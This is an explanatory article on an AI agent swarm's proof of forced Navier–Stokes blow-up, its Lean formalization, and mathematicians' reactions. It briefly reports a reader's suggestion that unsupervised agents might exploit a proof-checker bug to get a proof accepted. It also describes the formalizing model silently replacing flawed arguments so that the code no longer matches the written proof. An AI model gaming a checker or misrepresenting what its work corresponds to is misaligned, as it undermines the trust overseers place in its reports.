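# What mathematicians learned from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

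## The Navier–Stokes problem and OpenAI's answer

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of liquids and gases. They date from the nineteenth century and are named after Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes. Engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For about ninety years, mathematicians could not settle whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether some part of the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. They call the second possibility blow-up, or a singularity.

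On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI agents found the 166-page proof, and a computer checked every step. Two weeks later, NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it.

### The equations

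At each point x and time t the fluid has a velocity u, which has three components, and a pressure p, which is a single number. For a fluid of constant density the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

The first line is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, applied to a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed place. The term (u·∇)u, called advection, is the change in velocity due to the parcel's movement from place to place. For example, water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch of river, even if the flow at each spot never changes. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low. The term νΔu is friction between neighbouring parcels that move at different speeds, and ν is the viscosity, which is large for honey and small for water. The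 last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second line makes the fluid incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction stretches it in another.

Most of the difficulty comes from advection. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes on a lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, explains that the velocity affects its own evolution through the advection term, so steep changes in speed can grow steeper. Incompressibility rules out the simplest route to a singularity, in which fluid piles up at a point.

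Viscosity works against the steepening, and it acts faster at smaller scales. It takes a time of about ℓ²/ν to even out differences in speed over a distance ℓ, so a structure half as wide fades four times as fast. Fluid moving at speed U crosses the same distance in a time ℓ/U. If a flow concentrates into a region whose width ℓ keeps shrinking, viscosity eventually smears it out unless its speed grows at least as fast as 1/ℓ. This is roughly why people expected viscosity to prevent blow-up. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Many did believe in one for the Euler equations, which are the same equations with ν set to zero.

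Several partial results gave mathematicians reason to expect that solutions stay smooth. In two dimensions they stay smooth forever. In three dimensions they also do if the initial velocity is small enough, and any smooth initial velocity gives a smooth solution for at least a short time. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions in a weaker, averaged sense always exist, but nobody could show that they stay smooth.

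The obstacle was that energy, the main quantity mathematicians know how to keep bounded, does little to restrict small, violent eddies. If a solution of the equations without a force is shrunk by a factor λ and its speeds are multiplied by λ, the result, λu(λx, λ²t), is also a solution, but has only 1/λ of the original's kinetic energy. (In two dimensions the same rescaling leaves the energy unchanged.) In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, altered the advection term so that it still obeyed the energy law and essentially all the standard estimates, then proved that the altered equation has solutions that blow up. A proof that real flows stay smooth would therefore have had to use some finer property of the true equations.

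### Four ways to win the prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description is by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University. To give solvers some leeway, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: In infinite space, with no outside force, every smooth initial velocity that fades quickly at large distances leads to a solution that stays smooth, with bounded energy, for all time.
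- B: The same holds for periodic flows, which repeat in a cubic grid. Again there is no force.
- C: In infinite space, there are a smooth initial velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.
- D: The same breakdown occurs for some periodic flow, again with a force allowed.

OpenAI proved C and D.

A blow-up with no force would disprove A and also prove C, since the force in C can be chosen to be zero. A blow-up that needs a force proves C without disproving A. So the problem is solved as Fefferman described it, but many specialists had a different problem in mind. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explained on the day of the announcement that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down, because they assume it makes no difference.

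Known theorems did not extend OpenAI's result to the unforced case. Tao (2013), in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier–Stokes global regularity problem*, had proved several implications between versions with and without a force. One says that if periodic flows behave well under forcing, then the prize problem has smooth solutions. Alternative D makes that assumption false, so the implication gives no information about unforced flows. Removing the force from OpenAI's example does not settle the unforced case either, because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without the force.

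In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) announced on 20 November that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI heavily to find an unforced singularity for Navier–Stokes. This result is separate from the one OpenAI published in September.

### What OpenAI proved

The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is as follows. For every viscosity ν > 0 there exist a force f, a velocity u and a pressure p with these properties:

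- The force is smooth everywhere and vanishes outside a bounded region of space and a bounded interval of time.
- The velocity and pressure are smooth for 0 ≤ t < 1, satisfy the equations with this force, and vanish outside one fixed bounded region.
- The fluid starts at rest: u = 0 at t = 0.
- The kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound for all t < 1.
- The greatest speed in the fluid is unbounded as t approaches 1.

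Alternative C follows because smooth solutions with bounded energy are unique. If such a solution existed for all time with the same force and initial velocity as u, it would agree with u up to time 1. But its speed in the bounded region would stay finite as time approached 1, and the speed of u does not. Alternative D follows by rescaling the flow to fit inside a single cell of the periodic grid, so that it doesn't overlap the copies in neighbouring cells.

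A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. It is analytic, which is a stricter condition, if near each point it also equals its own power series. The values of an analytic function on any small region determine it everywhere, so if it is zero on one region, it is zero everywhere. This isn't true of all smooth functions. A standard example is the function that equals 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0. It has derivatives of every order at x = 0 and all of them are zero, so its power series there is zero too, yet the function is positive for every x > 0. OpenAI's force is smooth, but it can't be analytic because it is zero outside a bounded region without being zero everywhere. The Clay rules require only smoothness. The theorem doesn't settle whether an analytic force could produce the same breakdown.

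Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the force to be smooth. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations for some force f, which can be found by substituting the velocity and pressure into the equations and calculating the imbalance. One could therefore write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force it requires. If the flow is chosen carelessly, that force also becomes infinite, and the example shows only that an infinite force can produce infinite speed. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the separate terms of the equation may grow without limit while their sum remains smooth up to and through time 1. Their solution is a spinning column of fluid that spirals inward, narrowing and speeding up, with small oscillating flows around it that cancel the part of the imbalance no smooth force could supply.

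The energy stays finite while the speed does not because the fast-moving core of the column shrinks quickly enough. Write τ = 1 − t for the time remaining. The top speed in the core grows like τ^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a small fixed positive number (the OpenAI manuscript writes h for δ/2), and the core's volume shrinks like τ^((3−δ)/2). Its energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it scales like τ^((1−3δ)/2), which tends to zero. With δ = 0 the speed would grow at exactly the rate that the rescaling described above leaves unchanged, so the actual growth is only slightly faster than that rate. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since rewritten the proof and included the growth rate in the theorem. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), they show that the maximum speed near the end is at least a constant times τ^(−(1+δ)/2),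 which is a stronger result than showing that the speed is unbounded.

The result does not make aircraft less safe. Real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as continuous at every scale. Engineers and forecasters use the equations in settings that the result does not affect, as Freiberger (2026) wrote in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* the day after the announcement.

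### How the agents found it

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and they decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems. They ran many coordinated copies of the model as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored version of the internet. Some groups of agents received alternatives A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

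The researchers also set easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. Nearly 100 agents solved this problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and concentrated on Navier–Stokes. Groups of agents explored different approaches, and the researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings and share them with the others. "Our role was like a bumble bee," the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts said in Metz's New York Times report, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

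The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write. NPR applied OpenAI's public prices to the token count and estimated a cost of $6–10 million, or $15–20 million for all the problems together. The estimate is rough because those prices are for a different, released model, though Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also spoke of several million dollars. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, has questioned how independent the run was; Bubeck denied using the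 pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

By this account, people chose the problem, divided up the work and decided which findings to circulate, while the agents produced the findings. Nobody had to follow the whole argument for the proof to be written or to pass the computer check.

### Knowing that and knowing why

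A mathematician who trusts the computer check knows that alternative C is true, but cannot tell from that alone whether a slightly different force would have prevented the singularity, whether the mechanism could work in other equations, or where in the 166 pages the main idea is. People had hoped for answers to such questions. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper grasp of the problem would likely yield "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids."

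Tao had worried about this gap before the proof appeared. In a post of 3 September, quoted in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he used Navier–Stokes as his example of a problem that might stop leading to further advances if its solution were mainly AI-generated. After the announcement he compared such solutions to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym.

Understanding is harder to check than a proof because no program can certify it. But it affects what people can do, and four of these effects are fairly easy to observe.

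1. Someone can explain the idea briefly. This happened almost at once with the proofs that Buckmaster and Alpöge released just before OpenAI's. After a phone call with Buckmaster, Tao (2026) set out their strategy in a few sentences: keep adding small, rapidly oscillating corrections to a flow, and let the slower parts of the flow amplify each one until it takes over.
2. Someone can say which steps matter. Gómez-Serrano's complaint to NPR was that OpenAI's paper does not separate the important parts from the routine ones. A reader who can do so has learned something that the computer check does not provide.
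3. Someone can simplify the argument, by shortening it or by replacing a special device with a standard one. Here the main evidence is Lei and Ren's rewriting, which opens with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026).
4. Someone can use it to prove something new. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, started from OpenAI's solution and constructed a blow-up near every given smooth flow, with the same initial velocity.

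Mathematicians can build on a result without understanding its proof, so new theorems don't necessarily show that they understand it. Cao and colleagues cut a small hole in the given flow, where the velocity is zero, and place a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution inside it, so that the two never interact. For that step they need to know that OpenAI's solution exists and stays within a bounded region, but not why it blows up.

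## What the computer check of the proof shows

Cao and colleagues could rely on OpenAI's blow-up because a computer had checked the proof, and NPR cited the same check as the reason few mathematicians think the result is wrong. The check settles whether the theorem is true, but not whether all 166 pages of the manuscript are right, because the proof the computer checked differs in places from the written one.

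### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes this history in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the day after OpenAI's announcement.

A proof in Lean, like a proof on paper, consists of definitions, a stated theorem, and a chain of steps that leads to the theorem. An author writing on paper can skip a step that any expert could fill in, but in Lean every step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems by one of a fixed set of rules. One rule is that a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q together give a proof of Q.

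Almost everyone uses commands called tactics to search for a suitable chain of these elementary steps instead of writing them out. The tactic `ring`, for example, proves algebraic identities such as (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean then passes the finished chain to its kernel, a small program that checks each step and rejects any bad one, whether a tactic or an AI agent produced it. A reader therefore doesn't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

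There are two obvious ways around the kernel, and both are easy to look for. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and it lets authors add axioms of their own. A careful user therefore checks that the finished theorem depends on no `sorry` and on no axioms beyond the three standard ones of classical mathematics. (One of the three, for instance, allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that has at least one.)

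The kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what people take them to mean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give essentially this example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In it, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every n equals n + 0. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes n equal to 0, and the kernel accepts theorems proved about n because they are true of 0, even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

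### The formalization and who has checked it

OpenAI's formalization is 616,274 lines of Lean, according to an audit published on the day of the announcement and cited in Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). That is about 3,700 lines for each page of the manuscript.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the formalization in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares that with a 2005 rule of thumb that a person needs a 40-hour week to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, or more than sixty years of full-time work. Without the factor of 20, the estimate is still 6,640 hours, or over three years.

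The code is in a public repository, NavierStokesAndEuler, which also holds the formalization of OpenAI's result on the Euler equations. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can download the code and run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. On 17 September an outsider, Santibañez-Leal, reported rebuilding the proof and auditing its axioms. Gamburd notes that this report did not cover the result for periodic flows. As of 20 September, Gamburd had found no announcement of anyone outside the company confirming that the formal statements match alternatives C and D of the prize problem.

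A recent project on a theorem in quantum computing illustrates what such a confirmation involves. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code. The researchers supervising them used software to audit the axioms and to compare the theorem with a separate copy of the intended statement. Then, together with an author of the original mathematical paper, they read the main theorem and every definition it uses, down to Lean's basic notions, to look for conclusions weaker than the paper's and for unintended assumptions.

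### The formal statement

The part of the Navier–Stokes theorem that needs this kind of reading is short. The statement for periodic flows (alternative D) is called `breakdownStatement`, and Gamburd reprinted it. Its clauses are as follows.

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ ν : ℝ, 0 < ν →` | For every positive real number ν (the viscosity) |
| `∃ u : VelocityField, ∃ p : PressureField,` | there are a velocity u and a pressure p, |
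| `∃ f : VelocityField,` | a force f, |
| `∃ K : Set Space,` | and a set K of points in space |
| `CandidateProperties ν u p f K` | that together satisfy a list of conditions defined elsewhere in the code, |
| `∧ ¬ Nonempty (GlobalSmoothSolution ν f)` | and no smooth solution with this viscosity and this force exists for all time. |

The force has the type `VelocityField`, which looks odd but is harmless. It has this type only because a force, like a velocity, assigns three numbers to each point and moment.

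The two long names need more careful checking, because the kernel would accept the same proof if they were called A and B. A reader has to open `CandidateProperties` and see whether it contains the properties the theorem is supposed to guarantee, such as that the force is smooth, that u and p satisfy the equations before time 1, and that they stay inside one cell of the periodic grid.

The last clause states the breakdown. `GlobalSmoothSolution` takes the viscosity and the force as inputs but no initial velocity, so a reader must confirm that its definition has the fluid start at rest. Some flows must also be able to satisfy the definition. If it contained an impossible condition by mistake, no flow would qualify, and the clause would be trivially true. A simple test is to set f = 0, in which case a fluid that never moves should qualify as a global smooth solution.

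The proof below the statement takes fewer than ten lines and rescales the flow for alternative C into one for alternative D. It depends on the other 616,000 lines. The kernel checks all of these lines, so someone who wants to know only whether D is true can read just the statement, the definitions it uses, and the notions behind them, such as smoothness, which come from Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library.

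### Why few mathematicians doubt the result

After the computer check, the result could be wrong only if the kernel has a bug or the formal statement differs from the intended one.

Readers of Computational Complexity discussed both the day after the announcement. One had asked better-informed people and had the impression that bugs in Lean appear only in examples built to provoke them, and that a misstated theorem is more likely. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find a bug and exploit it. This is conceivable, since the agents' task was to get a proof accepted. But any such exploit would have to be in the public code, and Lei and Ren have since written a proof on paper, which a bug in Lean could not affect.

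There is no serious reason left to doubt that the theorem is proved, and some of the best evidence comes from critics. Bastounis and colleagues closely compared parts of the Lean code with the manuscript to show that the two do not correspond, but they still concluded that the code establishes the theorem. Quanta Magazine also reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

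The Clay Mathematics Institute has been slower to commit. On 11 September it said that it was contemplating the announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled". It called its process "deliberately unhurried" and promised updates, according to Gamburd. Its caution has more to do with the prize rules than with any particular doubt about the proof. According to Physics Today's *Fluid dynamics proof may claim million dollar math prize* (2014), about Mukhtarbay Otelbayev's claim to have solved the same problem, a winning solution must appear in a journal of worldwide repute and then go two years without a successful challenge. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of its release, the two years would run until September 2028.

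In 2014, most mathematicians were waiting for an English translation of Otelbayev's proof, which he had published in Russian, before they could begin to judge it. Because Lean had checked the 2026 proof, they could accept the theorem within days, before most of them had read any of the argument.

### The checked proof and the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code is not a translation of the manuscript, and worked through two examples. The kernel's check of the code therefore does not show that each of the manuscript's 166 pages is correct.

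The first concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function of two variables that repeats in both directions, and N is the rate of change along the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). The manuscript needs to show that if F has enough bounded derivatives, then the solution φ can be bounded too. F can be written as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), which give the wave's frequency. Solving the equation then means dividing the size of each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, this number is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both zero, but it can be as small as about 1/|k|. The division can therefore make a wave larger by a factor of about |k|.

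Taking m derivatives of φ adds another factor of |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^(−(m+4)), so the terms in the sum shrink like |k|^(−3). In two dimensions that sum is finite, and the manuscript's bound follows. The Lean code requires m + 5 derivatives of F and uses a sum whose terms shrink like |k|^(−4). It therefore proves a weaker bound than the manuscript's, though evidently one strong enough for the theorem.

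The second example comes from the proof that two solutions with the same force and the same starting velocity must be equal, which OpenAI needs to get from the blow-up to alternative C. At one point the manuscript bounds a term involving the pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also involves the gradient of that difference, and neither version obviously implies the other. To prove its bound, the manuscript cites a published theorem on how an operator called the Riesz transform acts on functions whose 3/2 power has a finite integral. The Lean proof uses only the corresponding fact for functions whose square has a finite integral, which is much easier to prove.

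Bastounis and colleagues gave both passages to GPT-6 Astra, the model that had written the Lean code, and it found each discrepancy in about three minutes.

This happens because an AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, runs the check, and revises until the kernel accepts the result. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written proof. In a small experiment, the same researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned Lean code with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted it. If the manuscript contained a similar error, the formalization could have repaired it without anyone noticing.

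None of this shows an error in the manuscript, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim there is one. It does mean that anyone reading the 166 pages has to check each lemma in the usual way. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether its definitions make sense and a faithful translation exists. People can still compare one manuscript with one repository, but slowly. The type checker in *Unit* (2026), a system for checking formal proofs, is designed to make such comparisons easier by pairing each notion in a detailed written proof with one formal definition, and each lemma or step with one formal declaration.

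### What acceptance leaves out

For someone who wants to understand the blow-up, the larger limitation is that the kernel's check doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones. The kernel accepts the bound for Nφ = F in the same way as the cancellation that keeps the force smooth while the speed becomes infinite. Bastounis and colleagues noticed that the repository even contains a pressure bound that the Navier–Stokes theorem does not seem to use. Lean can list the earlier results a theorem depends on, so a reader could remove unused ones like this, but an enormous number of lemmas would remain, all necessary and most presumably routine.

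The two mismatches help somewhat in locating the proof's main idea. In both places the manuscript and the code use different arguments and the theorem still holds, so it is unlikely to lie in either of those arguments. But people had to compare the two proofs to find this out.

The kernel's acceptance also doesn't explain why the small oscillating flows can cancel what they have to cancel. On its page about the problem, which Gamburd quotes, the Clay Institute values a proof because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". In earlier computer proofs, such as the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, people devised the strategy and could explain it from the start.

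Fortnow suggested in Computational Complexity that researchers can now use Lean as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used Lean this way, and held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. OpenAI, however, published a write-up alongside its code, and mathematicians had to look there for the explanation.

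## What mathematicians said after trying to read the proof

When NPR published its interviews on 22 September, mathematicians had had the manuscript for two weeks, and hardly anyone doubted the theorem. The article is about how little they had learned from the proof.

James Maynard, a number theorist at the University of Oxford and a Fields Medalist, said it is hard to extract human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano, who studies singularities in fluids, called the paper "not written for humans", though he thought it could still help people after serious rewriting. Buckmaster also criticized the writing. Martin Hairer, another Fields Medalist, who works on differential equations with random terms, said the field had already come close to a solution. Complaints about the paper did not turn into doubts about the result because of computer checking.

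The headline, that humanity had learned nothing so far, is stronger than what the mathematicians said in these interviews. Maynard said that understanding is hard to extract from the proof, which leaves open how much there is to extract. Gómez-Serrano evidently believed the paper contained something to learn, since otherwise there would be no point in rewriting it.

Four people are also a small sample, and NPR chose them. Only Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster specialize in blow-up. Maynard would presumably find any 166-page paper on fluids slow to read, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Two weeks is also short compared with the roughly three years other mathematicians needed to write out full accounts of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved. Perelman posted that proof in 2002 and 2003, in papers that were also terse.

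### What is wrong with the writing

The complaints to NPR cover four separate defects.

OpenAI's manuscript doesn't identify the few most important steps in the proof, so readers had to work them out for themselves. Mathematicians usually point these out near the start of a long paper so that readers know what to study most closely.

Gómez-Serrano complained that the proof **doesn't separate routine steps from new ones**. This differs from the previous complaint because a step can be both essential and old. For example, the proof of alternative C needs the uniqueness of smooth solutions, but specialists have known facts of this kind for decades and could skip the passage if they knew it contained nothing new.

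**The manuscript doesn't explain how its ideas are used in later steps.** For example, its bound for Nφ = F uses up four derivatives of F. The exact number doesn't matter later, since the Lean proof works with five. But a careful reader who isn't told this has to remember the number four through the rest of the proof, along with the constants and exponents from every other lemma.

The manuscript is difficult because each page takes so much work to read, not because it is especially long. For comparison, Harald Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, eventually ran to more than 500 pages, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. A patient editor could fill in the skipped steps, but the manuscript would then be longer, and the important parts would be even harder to find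 unless the editor also marked them.

The way companies train these models may explain some of this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem, and feedback reinforces those that lead to a right answer. Metz notes that this works very well for mathematics but badly for creative writing, where right and wrong are hard to define. The explanation of a proof is likewise hard to judge, because a program can reward a model for reaching a correct theorem but has no comparable test of whether a reader understands why the theorem is true.

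Cook, however, writing the day after the release, called the manuscript the human-readable proof and thought people were overlooking the Lean code. A paper in English and ordinary notation is readable compared with 616,000 lines of code, but Gómez-Serrano had a much higher standard in mind.

### Buckmaster's own AI-written proofs

The harshest descriptions of AI writing that September were about Buckmaster's own work with Alpöge, as Quanta Magazine makes clear, not OpenAI's paper. The pair had used models from several companies, including OpenAI. In the statement announcing their results, Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read" and said that one of the three papers they were releasing "can only be described as AI slop".

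Their experience gives a rough idea of how long the repair takes. According to Scientific American, they reached their proof for the Euler equations on 15 August, but the models' English explanation was barely readable. The pair went through it step by step, trying to understand it and rewrite it so that other researchers could follow. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August. They were still planning a more elegant write-up when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, and on 7 September they published what they had. So two mathematicians who had chosen the strategy themselves and could question the models at any time had not finished rewriting after more than two weeks. The readers NPR interviewed had about as long to study a proof found by someone else's agents.

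It is difficult to attribute Buckmaster's view of AI writing to rivalry with OpenAI, because he was at least as hard on his own drafts, even while claiming credit for their contents. He did have reasons to think poorly of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had beaten him to the full problem, and he suspected the company of using his work. In mid-October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) reported that he and Alpöge were still accusing OpenAI of ripping off their unpublished work, which the company had denied in September. But he also acknowledged the models' power, writing on the morning of OpenAI's announcement that it was a far bigger story than his own complaint.

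### The gym and the waterfall

On the day of the release, Tao told Metz that people learn from the effort of solving a problem, much as they get stronger at the gym by lifting a weight a hundred times. If AI does the solving, they miss the exercise. Unlike the complaints about the manuscript, this objection would apply equally if the manuscript were beautifully written.

Tao also told Metz that OpenAI was like a guide who discovers the way to a waterfall that nobody could find before. The route is useful, but once people know it, they follow it and explore less. A mathematician who fails to prove that flows stay smooth may learn why a certain estimate breaks down, or find a method that works for another equation. Mathematicians have less reason to make such attempts once the problem is solved.

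By September, Tao's concern had shifted from what AI understood to what people would understand. Earlier in 2026, after AI systems solved one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, he told the New York Times that the technology resembled "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test" without a deep understanding of the subject.

His images of the waterfall and the heavy lifting don't fully fit in this case, for two reasons. The proof was hard to follow, so readers still had plenty of work to do. Reconstructing the reasons behind its 166 pages gives a reader a good deal of practice, though without the false starts that come from not knowing the answer. There was also more than one way to solve a related problem. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster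 and Alpöge's. For Navier–Stokes itself, the methods were similar.

### How close the field already was

If mathematicians were already close to a proof, as Hairer's remark to NPR suggests, the manuscript may contain little new material, and people who know the earlier work should be able to find it.

Much of that work is by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University. By 2023, Quanta reported, they had proved that a version of the Euler equations with a messy force has solutions that develop singularities. They build a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. Martínez-Zoroa calls the combination an "infinite cascade". The combined flow blows up, but the combined force is no longer smooth, so the example does not meet the terms of the prize.

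The sum of infinitely many smooth functions can easily fail to be smooth. For example, the waves sin(4x)/2, sin(16x)/4, sin(64x)/8 and so on are each half as tall as the one before and oscillate four times as fast. Each wave is smooth, and because the heights shrink, the sum is finite everywhere. But the maximum slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum has no slope at any point. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa needed layers that would produce a singularity but whose forces would still add up to something with derivatives of every order. According to Quanta, this was the remaining obstacle, and both AI-assisted teams appeared to have overcome it.

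The American Mathematical Society took much the same view as Hairer, describing OpenAI's work as the final steps of the solution process, according to the technology site Stuff. Fefferman told Quanta that he was "thrilled" the problem was solved and that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Hairer also has a stake, since he belongs to a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI. That seems unlikely to explain his remark, because saying that others had done most of the work makes the company's achievement look smaller. But the remark might soften the charge that OpenAI took a great problem away from people who would have learned from solving it.

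The field as a whole was further from a solution than this suggests. Since 2013, most people working on blow-up had used computers to find a candidate singularity and then tried to prove that the true equations have one nearby. Before OpenAI's announcement, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* described a candidate of this kind for the Euler equations and said that proving it might take years. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were unusual in working without computers. Buckmaster wrote of their approach with a smooth force, "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it," as quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. He was arguing that OpenAI was unlikely to have found the approach by accident, so he had a reason to make the group sound small. Still, the few people who were close did not know how close they were, and Córdoba himself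 said on release day that a full solution would be "a big surprise for us".

Someone who knows the cascade can start the manuscript knowing what to look for, which is how the force stays smooth. Most analysts had never used the method, so even the routine parts were unfamiliar to them.

### Readers who found something of value

Much of the early praise was for the result. Fefferman was pleased that the problem was solved, and Fortnow called it "an incredible accomplishment" in Computational Complexity while admitting he was still working out what had happened. Neither was commenting on the ideas in the manuscript. Much of the other commentary was about AI in general or the company's conduct. A panel of well-known mathematicians, including Peter Scholze and Geordie Williamson, discussed the rapid rise of AI at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum on 15 September, according to Live Science's *'Predatory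 behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*.

People who spent weeks working on the manuscript provide better evidence that it contains usable ideas. Gómez-Serrano said that serious rewriting could make it helpful. Lei and Ren later did such a rewrite, which specialists don't usually do unless they expect to learn something from the argument.

In a second release of AI-written proofs, on 6 October, OpenAI published more than 350 results across many fields, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Others were alarmed. OpenAI later corrected or withdrew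 some of the papers. Only about a third of the results came with formal proofs, so readers of the rest also had to worry about whether the arguments were right.

Within two days, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected short responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Many such responses express astonishment, but Roman Sauer's is unusually specific. Sauer described a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a curved space) with a measurable object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's view, could hardly be further apart. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

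Sauer could see this in a night or two because the trick was already familiar. The model had used it in a new place, and a reader who knows a tool well can recognize that without following every line. For Navier–Stokes, the readers best placed to do the same are Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and the few people who had taken up their method. Maynard, a number theorist, didn't have that advantage. So the two papers could be equally badly written even though Sauer was enthusiastic and Maynard had difficulty.

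The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was similarly hopeful about the October papers. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do all sorts of new things with those ideas, some of them practical. Aaronson gave this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. On this view, even a badly written proof can be very valuable if someone explains it.

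## The rewritten proof, first half: a collapsing vortex

Lei and Ren wrote such an explanation of the Navier–Stokes proof. They posted *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* on 29 September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's release, and *Part II* on 5 November. They offer the papers as a "readable and accessible" account and claim no original mathematics.

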